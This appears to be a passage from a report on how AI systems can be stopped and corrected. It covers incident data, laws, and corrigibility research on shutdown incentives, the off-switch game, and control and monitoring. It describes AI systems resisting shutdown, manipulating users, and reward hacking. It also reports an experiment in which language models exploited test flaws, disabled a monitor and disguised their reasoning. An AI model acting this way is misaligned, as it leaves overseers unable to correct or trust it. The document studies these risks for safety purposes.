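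A firm that can intervene may also be tempted to test less. If this firm tested for only 500 hours, it could rule out only fault rates above 6 per 1,000 hours, and the possible daily loss would double. Boeing similarly relied on pilots to override MCAS, so it didn't do the more rigorous analyses that might have exposed the danger. Intervention makes early use safer only if the firm doesn't offset the added safety by taking more risk elsewhere.

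### Somebody answerable

A person who can stop a system can be asked why she didn't. This gives her a reason to pay attention, and gives people harmed by the system someone to hold responsible. But this works only if she can control the system. Perez cites the term "liability sponge," coined by Elish and Hwang, for a human who absorbs the blame for an automated system without being able to control it. A clerk with a minute per case and no independent information is in this position.

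When anyone can press a stop button, it can be harder to hold someone responsible for a stop. It may be impossible to find out afterwards who stopped an escalator, for example, and in 1997 an American court declined to infer that the shop operating an escalator was at fault for a sudden stop. A warehouse could reduce this problem by recording which button someone pressed and when, while still letting anyone press it.

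Naming a responsible person in advance doesn't guarantee that the controls work. A US rule required Knight's chief executive to certify each year that the firm's controls complied with the law. In March 2012 he instead signed a statement that the firm had "processes" to comply. According to the SEC, he did not notice the drafting error and believed he was certifying the controls themselves. The SEC held Knight to account only after the loss, when the firm paid $12 million to settle the first charges brought under this rule (SEC, 2013).

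### How often people stop harmful AI

The finding that nobody stopped the system in about 80 percent of recorded AI incidents comes from the AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a nonprofit. Perez used its May 2026 edition, which contains 1,480 reports of harm or near harm from 2003 to 2026. He set aside 80 to develop his rules for classifying incidents. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified the other 1,400. Perez resolved their disagreements by rules he had fixed beforehand and decided the hard cases himself. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

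In 972 of these incidents nobody and nothing stopped the system. The other 241 stops consisted of:

- 76 decisions by companies, such as Microsoft's withdrawal of its chatbot Tay in 2016
- 58 orders by government agencies
- 41 court orders
- 34 cut-offs by platforms or infrastructure providers
- 32 technical stops inside the system itself

Technical stops were the rarest kind, but not necessarily the least useful, because the database probably leaves out many cases in which they prevented harm.

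For each incident without a stop, Perez also asked whether one would have been feasible. The answer was never "impossible even in principle". In 340 cases somebody could have used an existing stop but did not. In the other 632 a stop was possible, but either the technical means or the authority to use them was missing:

| Type of harm | Authority missing | Technical means missing | Share missing authority |
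|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, illustrates missing authority. It influenced bail and sentencing decisions in the United States for years after researchers had documented its errors and racial bias. Anyone with the authority could have stopped using it at once, but no institution was responsible for reviewing or withdrawing it. A security robot that ran into a small child in a shopping mall illustrates the technical gap, because it lacked the hazard detection that would have stopped it in time. Of the 51 technical gaps in the physical category, 18 involved chatbots and similar systems rather than machines, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice.

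Systems with more autonomy were stopped more often. Stops occurred in 18 percent of incidents with tools that only produce an output, 23 percent with systems that assist a human decision, and 32 percent with systems that pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision. The last group includes narrow systems such as self-driving cars. Perez found that the link between autonomy and stops remained when he took the type of harm into account, but he cannot tell whether institutions are warier of autonomous machines or the machines pose greater risks. Permits may also explain part of the difference, since a regulator can suspend a robotaxi company's licence more easily than it can halt an anonymous maker of deepfakes.

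Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved what Perez classifies as resistance to being stopped. In one, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer in 2022, though it may not have been trying to avoid him. In the other, the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers after its operators first tried to correct it. The low number fits the view that narrow systems seldom resist, but public reports rarely contain enough detail to reveal less obvious resistance.

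The database is a poor sample of AI failures in general because it over-represents recent and visible harms. Half of the retained incidents date from 2024 or later. The coding also depended partly on judgement. The two models' answers matched in about 80 percent of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60 percent on whether a stop was feasible. Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases where the answers matched and changed the coding of 5. His rules can also be hard to follow. They count it as a stop when Uber suspended its tests after a fatal crash, but not when the mall withdrew its robots within days of the collision, because the harm was already complete.

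The finding that authority was usually missing depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez counted deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps, although he accepts that reliable screening of such content is not technically feasible. If all 236 informational cases coded as missing authority were recoded as technical gaps, the share of missing authority would fall from 80 to 43 percent. The contrast between physical and other harms is more convincing because it is large, but he had not planned that comparison. The study also does not measure how much harm the 241 stops prevented, so it cannot show how much safer the ability to intervene makes a system.

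### What the law requires

The best-known legal duty to make AI systems stoppable is in Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which applies to high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants. The people who oversee such a system must be able to intervene in its operation or bring it to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or similar procedure. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must build in these controls and explain them in the instructions.

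Article 26(5) also requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the Act, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and in some cases to August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

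Perez identifies several gaps in these rules. The Act doesn't define a safe state or specify what evidence justifies a stop. The deployer has to judge the risk, but depends on the provider for much of the information. Public authorities can order a company to withdraw or disable a system, but they have no power to use the built-in stop. Providers must report serious incidents within 15 days, or 10 if somebody has died. Such reports can help with repairs, but at Knight's rate of loss they would come too late to limit the harm.

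Korea's arrangement is almost the opposite of the EU's, which requires a stop function that no public authority can operate. Under Article 60 of Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency can require developers, providers or users to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. They must comply unless they have good cause not to. But the responsible minister can only recommend that developers build in the shutdown function, so an agency can order the shutdown of a system that was never required to have one. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to end a violation after an investigation, but it adds no power to halt a running system.

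Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements to stop something in only seven: the EU Act, two Korean laws, two sets of Chinese rules, a Californian law and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. Only the EU Act, the older Korean law and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping a system in operation. The others mostly provide for suspending a service or ending a customer's right to use it. The Vietnamese law divides responsibility most completely, because after a serious incident developers and providers must repair, suspend or recall the system, and authorities can also require its suspension.

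Perez's count understates the law that applies to many narrow systems, because it leaves out rules for existing activities that now use AI, such as vehicle codes. Aviation regulators can ground aircraft, and California can suspend a robotaxi permit. The rule that Knight broke requires brokers to have controls that keep orders within preset financial limits, which in effect means an automatic stop. A self-driving car or trading program may therefore fall under stronger stopping rules than a general chatbot, even though those rules are not in any AI law.

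### Mistaken stops

An intervention can cause the harm it was meant to prevent, or do more harm than the fault it addresses. After the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. Perez reports that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. A federal court blocked the suspension because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government then issued a second suspension with the same effect. With AI, stopping a whole fleet of cars can be easier to justify, because cars that run identical software are likely to share its faults.

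The possibility of a mistake is no reason to wait for certainty. Let p be the probability that a fault is real, r the harm it does per minute, m the number of minutes that further investigation would take and C the cost of a needless stop. Stopping at once is better if

p × r × m > (1 − p) × C

Suppose a needless halt would have cost Knight $5 million and finding the cause would have taken 5 more minutes. With losses of $10 million a minute, stopping at once would have been better if the probability of a real fault was above about 9 percent. A faulty film recommender may lose so little per minute that its owner can investigate for a week before deciding whether to stop it.

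Designers can also make mistaken stops less disruptive. A robot that slows down or pauses disrupts work less than one that needs a technician to restart it. Making the stop harder to find also reduces misuse, but it can keep people from using the stop in an emergency. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalators' stop buttons for fear of pranksters, and ordered prominent signs only after an escalator had caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. Still, misuse can cause long delays. One British train operator counted 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018, which caused over 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. Fines deter some misuse without hiding the alarm from people who need it.

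### A way in for attackers

Every control that lets an authorised person change a system might also let an attacker change it. In 2017, investigators found malicious software, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. Attackers had designed it to reprogram the safety controllers that were supposed to bring the plant to a safe state, and had reached these controllers, the plant's last automatic protection. The software was discovered only because it accidentally caused a fault, and the controllers shut the plant down by default when a fault occurred.

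Systems should check who is giving a command and whether that person is authorized to give it. Perez wants these checks and the stop mechanism to work independently of the AI system. He describes an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative rights to a stranger who had copied the owner's display name. That agent was much more general than a warehouse robot, but a robot that accepts commands from any nearby phone has the same weakness.

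Checks also delay a halt in an emergency. A reasonable compromise is to match the check to the harm a false command could do. Anybody in a warehouse should be able to press the red button, since a false stop usually delays work by a few minutes. Changing the speed limit could require a password, and installing new code could require a second person's approval. Knight had no such check by a second person, and the SEC concluded that one could have revealed the missed server and prevented the loss. Where a sudden stop is dangerous, as in a chemical plant, the stop command also needs more protection against false use.

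### When the people in control have bad aims

A system that accepts every authorised change also accepts harmful ones. Volkswagen's managers and engineers had the company's diesel cars programmed to cheat in emissions tests. The cars did not resist their makers' instructions, but this did not protect the public. Perez uses the case to distinguish human resistance to regulation from resistance by a machine. The case also shows that openness to intervention protects people only to the extent that those with access can be trusted or kept in check.

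Designers can guard against misuse by building in limits that the owner can't easily remove, such as a top speed set in the motor controllers. This works for dangers that designers can define in advance, but it also slows legitimate changes. A narrow system usually can't provide protection beyond such limits, because recognising a harmful purpose requires knowledge far outside its task. A face recognition program that matches a photograph, for example, has no way to detect whether the user is looking for a lost child or following a former partner.

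Another reply is to give outsiders the power to intervene against the owner. A Brazilian court stopped face recognition in São Paulo's metro in 2022, and US courts imposed a $2.8 billion criminal penalty on Volkswagen and sent two of its employees to prison. But outsiders need evidence, which a dishonest owner can hide. When the US Federal Trade Commission orders a company to delete an AI model, it relies on the company's sworn statement that it did, and an outsider can't easily check whether somebody kept a copy.

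## Whether openness lasts when systems become more general

Suppose a warehouse replaces its carrying robots with one general-purpose system that moves boxes, answers customers, negotiates with suppliers and writes software. Researchers disagree about whether people could stop and redirect such a system as easily as they could the robots. Some think people can keep control by limiting what each AI system does, however capable it is. Others argue that narrow systems respond less well to people because they cannot take on new work. Others expect capable systems that pursue goals to lose the openness that narrow systems have by default.

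### Limiting what a system does

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a future in which AI systems can together do almost any task without an all-purpose agent in charge. Each system provides a service, such as translating texts or designing machine parts, and developing new services is itself a service. People's concrete goals guide the work.

Drexler gives translation as an example of a service that could safely exceed human ability. A translation system needs broad knowledge of the world, but its task can stay narrow. That knowledge might let it discover that people can switch it off, which is one of the three conditions for having a reason to resist. The other two would still be missing if the system could output only translations and were scored on each text separately.

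Drexler acknowledges that AI services also carry many risks. These services could help bad actors, or help someone build a dangerous general-purpose agent. He calls for further study of how to keep agent-like behaviour from emerging.

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, attributes the danger to the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. A chess engine is highly capable but narrow, and a self-driving car is autonomous but limited to driving. Aguirre wants governments to prevent systems that combine high levels of all three properties by capping computing power and holding developers strictly liable. Companies would instead build "Tool AI", which can be very capable but leaves people in control.

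This would keep many systems in the position that makes narrow AI easy to stop, but only if governments enforced the limits against companies that expect large profits from replacing workers. The three properties are also only a rough guide to whether a system will resist intervention. Fleet software with little generality or intelligence could learn to delay its own maintenance if maintenance lowers its score and it controls the schedule.

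### Taking on new work

*The Holon System* (Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel, 2022) starts with the example of a factory machine that assembles product X. Its owner tells it to stop at once, gives it the specification of product Y and a few new tools, and asks it to start assembling Y while avoiding certain defects. The paper calls the ability to respond immediately to such a request "Work on Command", and equates the generality of an intelligence with how far it has this ability.

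By this standard, most narrow systems are closed. Steunebrink and colleagues point out that training fixes a neural network's parameters before deployment. If the product or the factory then changes, the business has to pay experts to retrain the network and may have to halt production while they do it. Steunebrink and colleagues want a system that adapts while it works, meets deadlines, and remembers and reuses what it learned from earlier tasks.

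This view is compatible with the idea that limited scope protects openness, because stopping a system and giving it a new task are different demands. A machine that can only assemble X may be very easy to stop but impossible to switch to Y without an engineer. Aguirre includes the need for retraining in his definition of narrow AI.

Fixed parameters limit new work less than Steunebrink and colleagues suggest, since a chatbot can take on many new tasks from a description, without retraining. They could reply that the chatbot does not learn permanently from those tasks. Their paper describes the design of Holon, a system meant to do better, but reports no test of it.

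When an ordinary factory needs a machine to stop doing X and start doing Y, a worker presses the red stop button and engineers later prepare the machine for Y. A system built for Work on Command receives both the stop and the new task as instructions that it has to interpret. Steunebrink and colleagues also want it to have a causal model of its own capabilities, including its battery life. A model that lets a machine plan around a low battery might also let it predict what happens when somebody cuts the power. The ability that makes it more responsive to new work could therefore remove one reason it cannot resist being stopped. The factory can reduce this risk by keeping the red button and wiring it so that the system cannot interfere with it.

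### Why a capable system might resist

MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, is easy to shut down because it has no information that people can shut it down and no way to prevent it. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) contrasts it with an imagined robot that has a goal, knows about its off switch and can disable it. Whether the robot shuts down therefore depends partly on its goal, and many goals would give it a reason to stay on because it can achieve more while it is running.

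Solving this problem means designing an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goal competently. Soares and colleagues showed in 2015 that agents that maximise expected utility often have incentives to influence whether the button is pressed. Thornley proves three theorems that cover a wider class of agents and specify when such incentives lead to action. In these theorems, an agent "prefers" one outcome to another if it acts as though it did.

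In the first theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent the pressing or try to cause it. Suppose it expects somebody to press the button with a probability of 50 percent if it leaves the button alone, 10 percent if it interferes to prevent the pressing and 90 percent if it tries to cause it. An agent that prefers to stay on then has a 90 percent chance of doing so if it interferes, against 50 percent if it does not. The theorem says that it will reliably interfere, and that an agent that prefers to be shut down will reliably try to cause the pressing, under six conditions:

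- Its preference between two prospects does not depend on what other options it has.
- It thinks at least one step ahead and judges its actions by what it predicts will follow.
- It does not care, in itself, whether it has tried to influence the button.
- It does not care if probability shifts between outcomes to which it is indifferent.
- Its preferences are transitive: if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
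- If it prefers A to B, it prefers a higher chance of getting A instead of B, and vice versa.

This result doesn't apply to an agent with no preference about being shut down, but the second theorem shows that useful agents will often have such a preference. The theorem keeps the first and fifth conditions and adds completeness, which means that for any two prospects the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. In Thornley's example, an agent discovers 0 to 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, and it prefers more facts when the runs are equally long.

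Suppose this agent is indifferent between a short run with 5 facts and a long run with 3. It must then prefer a long run with 4 facts to the short run with 5. By the same reasoning, each short run can tie with at most one long run, so at most 6 of the 36 possible pairs of a short and a long run can be ties. In the other 30 or more pairs, the agent has a preference about how long it runs, which can give it a reason to influence the button.

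The first theorem assumes that influencing the button has no side effects, such as using up time or energy. The third theorem shows that a patient agent may accept such a cost. It requires the first and fifth conditions, completeness, and indifference between histories that have the same results at every step and end at the same time. Suppose the agent would rather discover 101 facts in the second step than 50 in the first, and that an extra step without discoveries makes no difference to it. It then prefers

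no facts, then 101 facts, then shutdown

to

50 facts, then shutdown

The agent would therefore give up 50 facts in the first step to stay switched on for the second. A more patient agent would give up more, but patience also helps make an agent useful.

A chess engine could meet all these conditions on preferences and still be easy to stop, because it has no move that affects the button. A system that can write software, use the internet and talk to people is more likely to have a way to affect it. The theorems do not predict how often real systems will resist, since a learned model may not behave as though it had stable preferences. Hudson cites evidence that some general-purpose models have resisted being changed or shut down.

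### Looking for a condition to break

Thornley uses the theorems to guide designers. An agent that is certain to leave the shutdown button alone must violate at least one of the theorems' conditions. For each condition, he asks whether an agent could violate it and still be useful, and whether violating it would keep the agent easy to shut down. He finds no condition for which both answers are clearly yes. An agent that never thinks ahead, for example, would be of little use.

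The third condition is the obvious one to break. Engineers could train an agent to avoid blocking the button by penalising it whenever it does. But the agent might learn to avoid only the methods that engineers penalised. A robot trained not to stand in front of the button might still persuade a worker not to press it. The agent's aversion might also be too weak to outweigh an opportunity much larger than any in training.

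Thornley has also explored breaking completeness, which would give the agent what he calls preferential gaps. It would neither prefer one of two prospects nor be exactly indifferent between them, so slightly improving one would not make the agent prefer it. The fact-finding agent could prefer more facts when comparing runs of equal length but have no preference between the short and long run in any of the 36 pairs. It would then have no reason to give anything up for a longer run. Hudson objects that Thornley's later version of this idea can reduce performance and does not ensure corrigibility, because the agent treats a tiny chance of continuing through a shutdown command as certain.

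### A machine that is unsure what people want

Designers could also try to build an AI system that treats a person's decision to stop it as useful information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this idea in a 2017 model called the off-switch game. A robot can take a proposed action, switch itself off, or wait while a person decides whether to switch it off. The robot's objective is to do what is good for that person, but it is uncertain what that is.

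Suppose it estimates that the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. If she always judges correctly, the expected values are:

acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

switching off: 0

waiting for her decision: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot does best by waiting, because she lets every good action go ahead and blocks every bad one. But suppose she judges wrongly with probability q, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

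0.6 × (1 − q) × 10 − 0.4 × q × 10 = 6 − 10q

This is more than 2 only if q is below 0.4. If the robot is instead 95 percent sure the action is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10q, so q must be below 0.05 for waiting to be better. In general, a robot that leans towards acting waits only if the person errs less often than the robot expects to err by acting.

This is reasonable if the robot's confidence is justified. But suppose the robot is 95 percent sure its action is good when the true probability is 60 percent, and the person errs in one case out of ten. Acting is really worth 2 and waiting is worth 6 − 1 = 5, but the robot acts because it estimates that acting is worth 9 and waiting 8.5. The incentive to wait disappears when the robot is badly mistaken and sure of itself, which is when people most need the switch. Carey and Everitt note that such systems may ignore instructions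 either because the person is not fully rational or because the system's initial assumptions are inaccurate. The approach also requires a robot that already aims at the person's good, and Hudson calls building one a difficult open problem.

### Defining human control

If openness no longer comes by default, designers need a definition of what they are trying to build. Carey and Everitt use the example of a future chatbot trained to keep people talking. It might talk a user out of leaving, or open a new window after she asks it to stop. They define human control by three properties:

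- Obedience: the system shuts down whenever the person asks it to.
- Vigilance: the person asks for a shutdown whenever, on the information she has, she would expect to be better off with the system off.
- Caution: shutting the system down would leave the person, on average, no worse off than a neutral baseline.

They write obedience as

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

where H = 0 means that the person requests a shutdown and S = 0 means that the system has shut down, along with any other agents it created. The "do" means that the request is imposed from outside, so the system must obey even a request that this person would never have made.

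A system is "shutdown instructable" if it is obedient and cautious and ensures that the person is vigilant. Carey and Everitt prove that such a system does not leave the person below the baseline on average. A vigilant person asks for a shutdown whenever she would expect to be better off without the system, and an obedient system complies. The average result is therefore at least as good as if the system always shut down, and caution ensures that always shutting down would keep her at or above the baseline on average.

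Caution keeps a system from making people too dependent on it to shut it down, even if it would still obey a request to do so. Suppose the warehouse system deletes the only record of where the goods are. A sensible manager would no longer ask it to shut down, because nobody could find anything without it.

Systems that always shut down at the right moment can still deprive people of control. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, a chatbot manipulates the user into asking for the opposite of what she wants, works out what she really wants and then disobeys her. She ends up with the right outcome, but if she came to care only about being obeyed, the chatbot would leave her worse off than if it had shut down. Carey and Everitt prove that a system keeps people in control through such changes of mind if and only if it obeys them and ensures their vigilance, provided the change does not make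 them less vigilant.

Vigilance is the hardest requirement because it must hold with certainty, and people who supervise machines lose attention and misjudge. It also depends on both the system and the particular person, so the same software could meet the definition with an alert dispatcher and fail it with a tired one. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that vigilance and caution both refer to what is really good for the person. If engineers could calculate that, they could build a system to pursue it directly and would need shutdown requests much less.

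The definition also permits some manipulation. A system could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, as long as they remained better off with it running. "Shutdown" is also hard to define for an advanced system, because switching off the controller of an electricity network may be dangerous, and switching off a system that has passed its work to other agents may achieve little. Carey and Everitt write that the system would ideally stop influencing the world and responsibly return control to the user.

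An older proposal, utility indifference, compensates an agent for being stopped, but it does not meet this definition. If a robot gets a reward of 10 for finishing its work and 1 for shutting down on request, designers add 9 when somebody presses the shutdown button. The robot expects 10 either way, so it gains nothing by influencing the button. But it also plans as though nobody will press the button, so it has no reason to keep the button working or to build helpers that obey it. A later variant, causal indifference, makes the agent prepare for both cases while ignoring its own influence on which one occurs. The agent then has a reason to build obedient helpers, but it still has no reason to keep people properly informed.

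### Giving the stop command strict priority

The robot in the off-switch game weighs human control against the value of its task, so a confident robot can decide that control is not worth the cost. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes an objective in which the task can never win:

score = α₁ × deference + α₂ × switch + α₃ × truth + α₄ × caution + α₅ × task

Deference is +1 if the system waits for human approval and −1 if it acts without approval or switches itself off. The switch term penalises any change in whether people can shut the system down, the truth term penalises false statements, and the caution term penalises actions that change what is possible afterwards. The weights decrease from α₁ to α₅, with gaps large enough that no gain on the task can make up for a loss on a safety term.

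Suppose the task is worth between −10 and 10, and the weights are 73, 43, 42, 41 and 1. Waiting gains the system 2 × 73 = 146 points. Acting could gain it at most 84 points for truth, 41 for caution and 20 for the task, or 145 in total. Waiting leaves the switch working, so the switch term cannot favour acting. The system therefore waits, however confident it is.

In the off-switch game, a robot that was 95 percent sure of its action would act without waiting for a person who errs one time in ten. Under strict priority it would wait. If its confidence were justified, it would lose half a point on average by waiting (8.5 instead of 9), but if the true probability were 60 percent, it would gain 3 points (5 instead of 2). The rule therefore protects against overconfidence. It also makes the robot wait however information is divided between robot and person, whereas Garber and colleagues found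 that a robot without this rule can become less likely to wait when the person has more information.

Nayebi also gives an upper limit on how often a system fails if it learns the score imperfectly. Failure means acting without approval, lying, switching itself off or taking an irreversible step. The limit is proportional to the size of the errors and shrinks as the gaps between the weights grow. The weights in the example only just satisfy his conditions. With these weights, an error of 0.01 points in the learned score puts the limit at about 12 percent if the smallest penalty for an irreversible step is half the largest. Larger weights lower the limit only if they do not also magnify the errors in the safety terms.

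The guarantee for systems that act over many steps is much weaker than it first appears. It requires each of three safety margins to exceed

2Mγ / (1 − γ)

where M is α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ plus the largest task score, and γ is the discount on later rewards. One of these margins is at most α₄, which is less than a quarter of M because it is the smallest of the four safety weights. The requirement can therefore hold only if γ / (1 − γ) is below 1/8, which means that γ must be below 1/9. A reward one step later would then count less than a ninth as much as the same reward now. A system that impatient could hardly plan a delivery, so the proof does not remove the conflict between patience and easy shutdown that Thornley describes.

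The proposal also requires a person to approve every action. A company with thousands of machines would face the kind of backlog that left Waymo's cars stopped at dark traffic lights, and a hurried reviewer might approve almost anything. Nayebi says his results are not a ready-made solution for current language models. He also proves that if an attacker has modified an agent, no general procedure can decide whether it will ever violate these rules, though an inspector can check its behaviour over a limited number of steps.

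### A goal that accepts changes

Hudson wants to keep an agent's original goal and remove only the incentive to protect it. His method, the corrigibility transformation, first gives the agent a reliable way to refuse any stop or change of goal without penalty. It then rewards each choice as though the agent had refused, and adds a small bonus if the agent accepts.

The off-switch world, with its corridor and its detour over the button that disables the switch, shows how this works. With the same routes and chance of a stop as before, and a bonus of 1 point, the values are:

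| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor, refuse a stop | 42 | 42 |
| Corridor, accept a stop | −29 | 43 |
| Detour, refuse a stop | 36 | 36 |
| Detour, accept a stop | 36 | 37 |

Under the original goal, the robot would take the corridor and refuse to stop. The detour is already a poor choice because it loses 6 points, while refusing loses none and achieves everything the detour would. Under the transformed goal, the robot takes the corridor and accepts a stop, as its designers want.

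The agent receives this reward when it chooses, before it acts, so a later shutdown cannot take the reward away. It considers only the reward for its present choice, which makes it completely impatient in the formal sense. It can still make far-sighted choices because that reward is a forecast of long-term results. This avoids the conflict in Thornley's third theorem, in which patience makes an agent more useful but also more willing to make sacrifices to influence the shutdown button.

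Hudson proves that the method works for any goal that does not include its own preservation as an end in itself. An agent with the transformed goal has no incentive to avoid changes sent through designated channels, and it performs as well as it would with the original goal until such a request arrives. The proof assumes that an action's results do not depend on which goal the agent has. An extended version also penalises the agent for creating other agents that would resist change, but designers have to know which actions create such agents.

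In a version of the off-switch world with two kinds of stop signal, the agent was supposed to disable the unauthorised one and accept the authorised one. Agents with the transformed goal usually did so, while agents trained in other ways almost never did. In a second small world, where an agent picks fruit and may receive a new goal, the transformed goal also came closest to producing the intended behaviour, though giving the agent a large reward for each update worked about as well.

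Hudson also tested three language models on programming tasks that they could pass only by exploiting flaws in the tests. The prompt told them that a second model would monitor their reasoning and that they would be shut down if it detected an intention to cheat. The results, averaged over the three models, were:

| Goal given in the prompt | Exploited the tests | Disabled the monitor | Tried to disguise their reasoning |
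|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the tests, with no mention that they could disable the monitor | 91.7% | 0% | 16.2% |
| Pass the tests, with the option to disable the monitor | 87.0% | 73.4% | 17.3% |
| Transformed version of the goal | 92.2% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

The transformed goal almost eliminated the models' attempts to avoid being stopped, but they cheated as often as before. So a system can become easier to correct without behaving any better before anyone corrects it. The models were following a goal described in a prompt, so the experiment does not show what they would do if they were trained on such a goal or if other instructions conflicted with it.

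Hudson acknowledges that an agent may do serious damage before anyone requests a change, or block a change as an unintended side effect. The method also does not discourage an agent from preventing changes if it loses nothing by doing so, so designers have to make sure that any interference with the channel carries at least a small penalty. A chess engine has no way to refuse a change, but an agent that is given one may use it if it learns the transformed goal imperfectly.

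### Keeping the switch out of reach

All these proposals depend on the system having the right objective, so engineers also want a switch that works if the objective is wrong. Specialists from 13 countries took this view in Singapore in May 2026, when they included interruptibility among ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. The stop mechanisms they call for sit outside the agent's reasoning, so they work without its cooperation, and a general system would be no more able to resist them than a chess engine is.

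Keeping a system from interfering with its off switch is harder when the system is general. A warehouse system that also writes software might gain access to the program that controls the switch, and one that talks to staff might persuade them not to use it.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) therefore sets out two lines of defence for Google DeepMind. The first is to train a model that does not pursue harmful goals. The second is to limit the harm if this training fails. Developers treat the model as an untrusted insider, restricting what it can access and monitoring what it does, much as a bank limits what a single employee can do. In the warehouse, for example, the system could draft orders to suppliers but not send them, and could have no access to the accounts that control its own shutdown.

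The second defence is meant for systems that knowingly act against their developers' intentions. Shah and colleagues treat mistakes separately. In their example, a system running a power grid overloads a line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. They expect testing, gradual deployment and automatic checks on a system's actions to reduce such mistakes considerably. Most failures of narrow systems are mistakes of this kind, which is one reason ordinary engineering has contained them fairly well.

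Monitoring also becomes harder as the system becomes more capable. Shah and colleagues plan to use AI for part of the oversight of systems that surpass human overseers, rather than rely on people alone. A simple program can check that a robot stays below its speed limit. Engineers can't write a similar rule for recognising a misleading e-mail to a supplier, so the program that checks the e-mails may have to be nearly as capable as the system that writes them, in which case people also need a way to stop the checking program.
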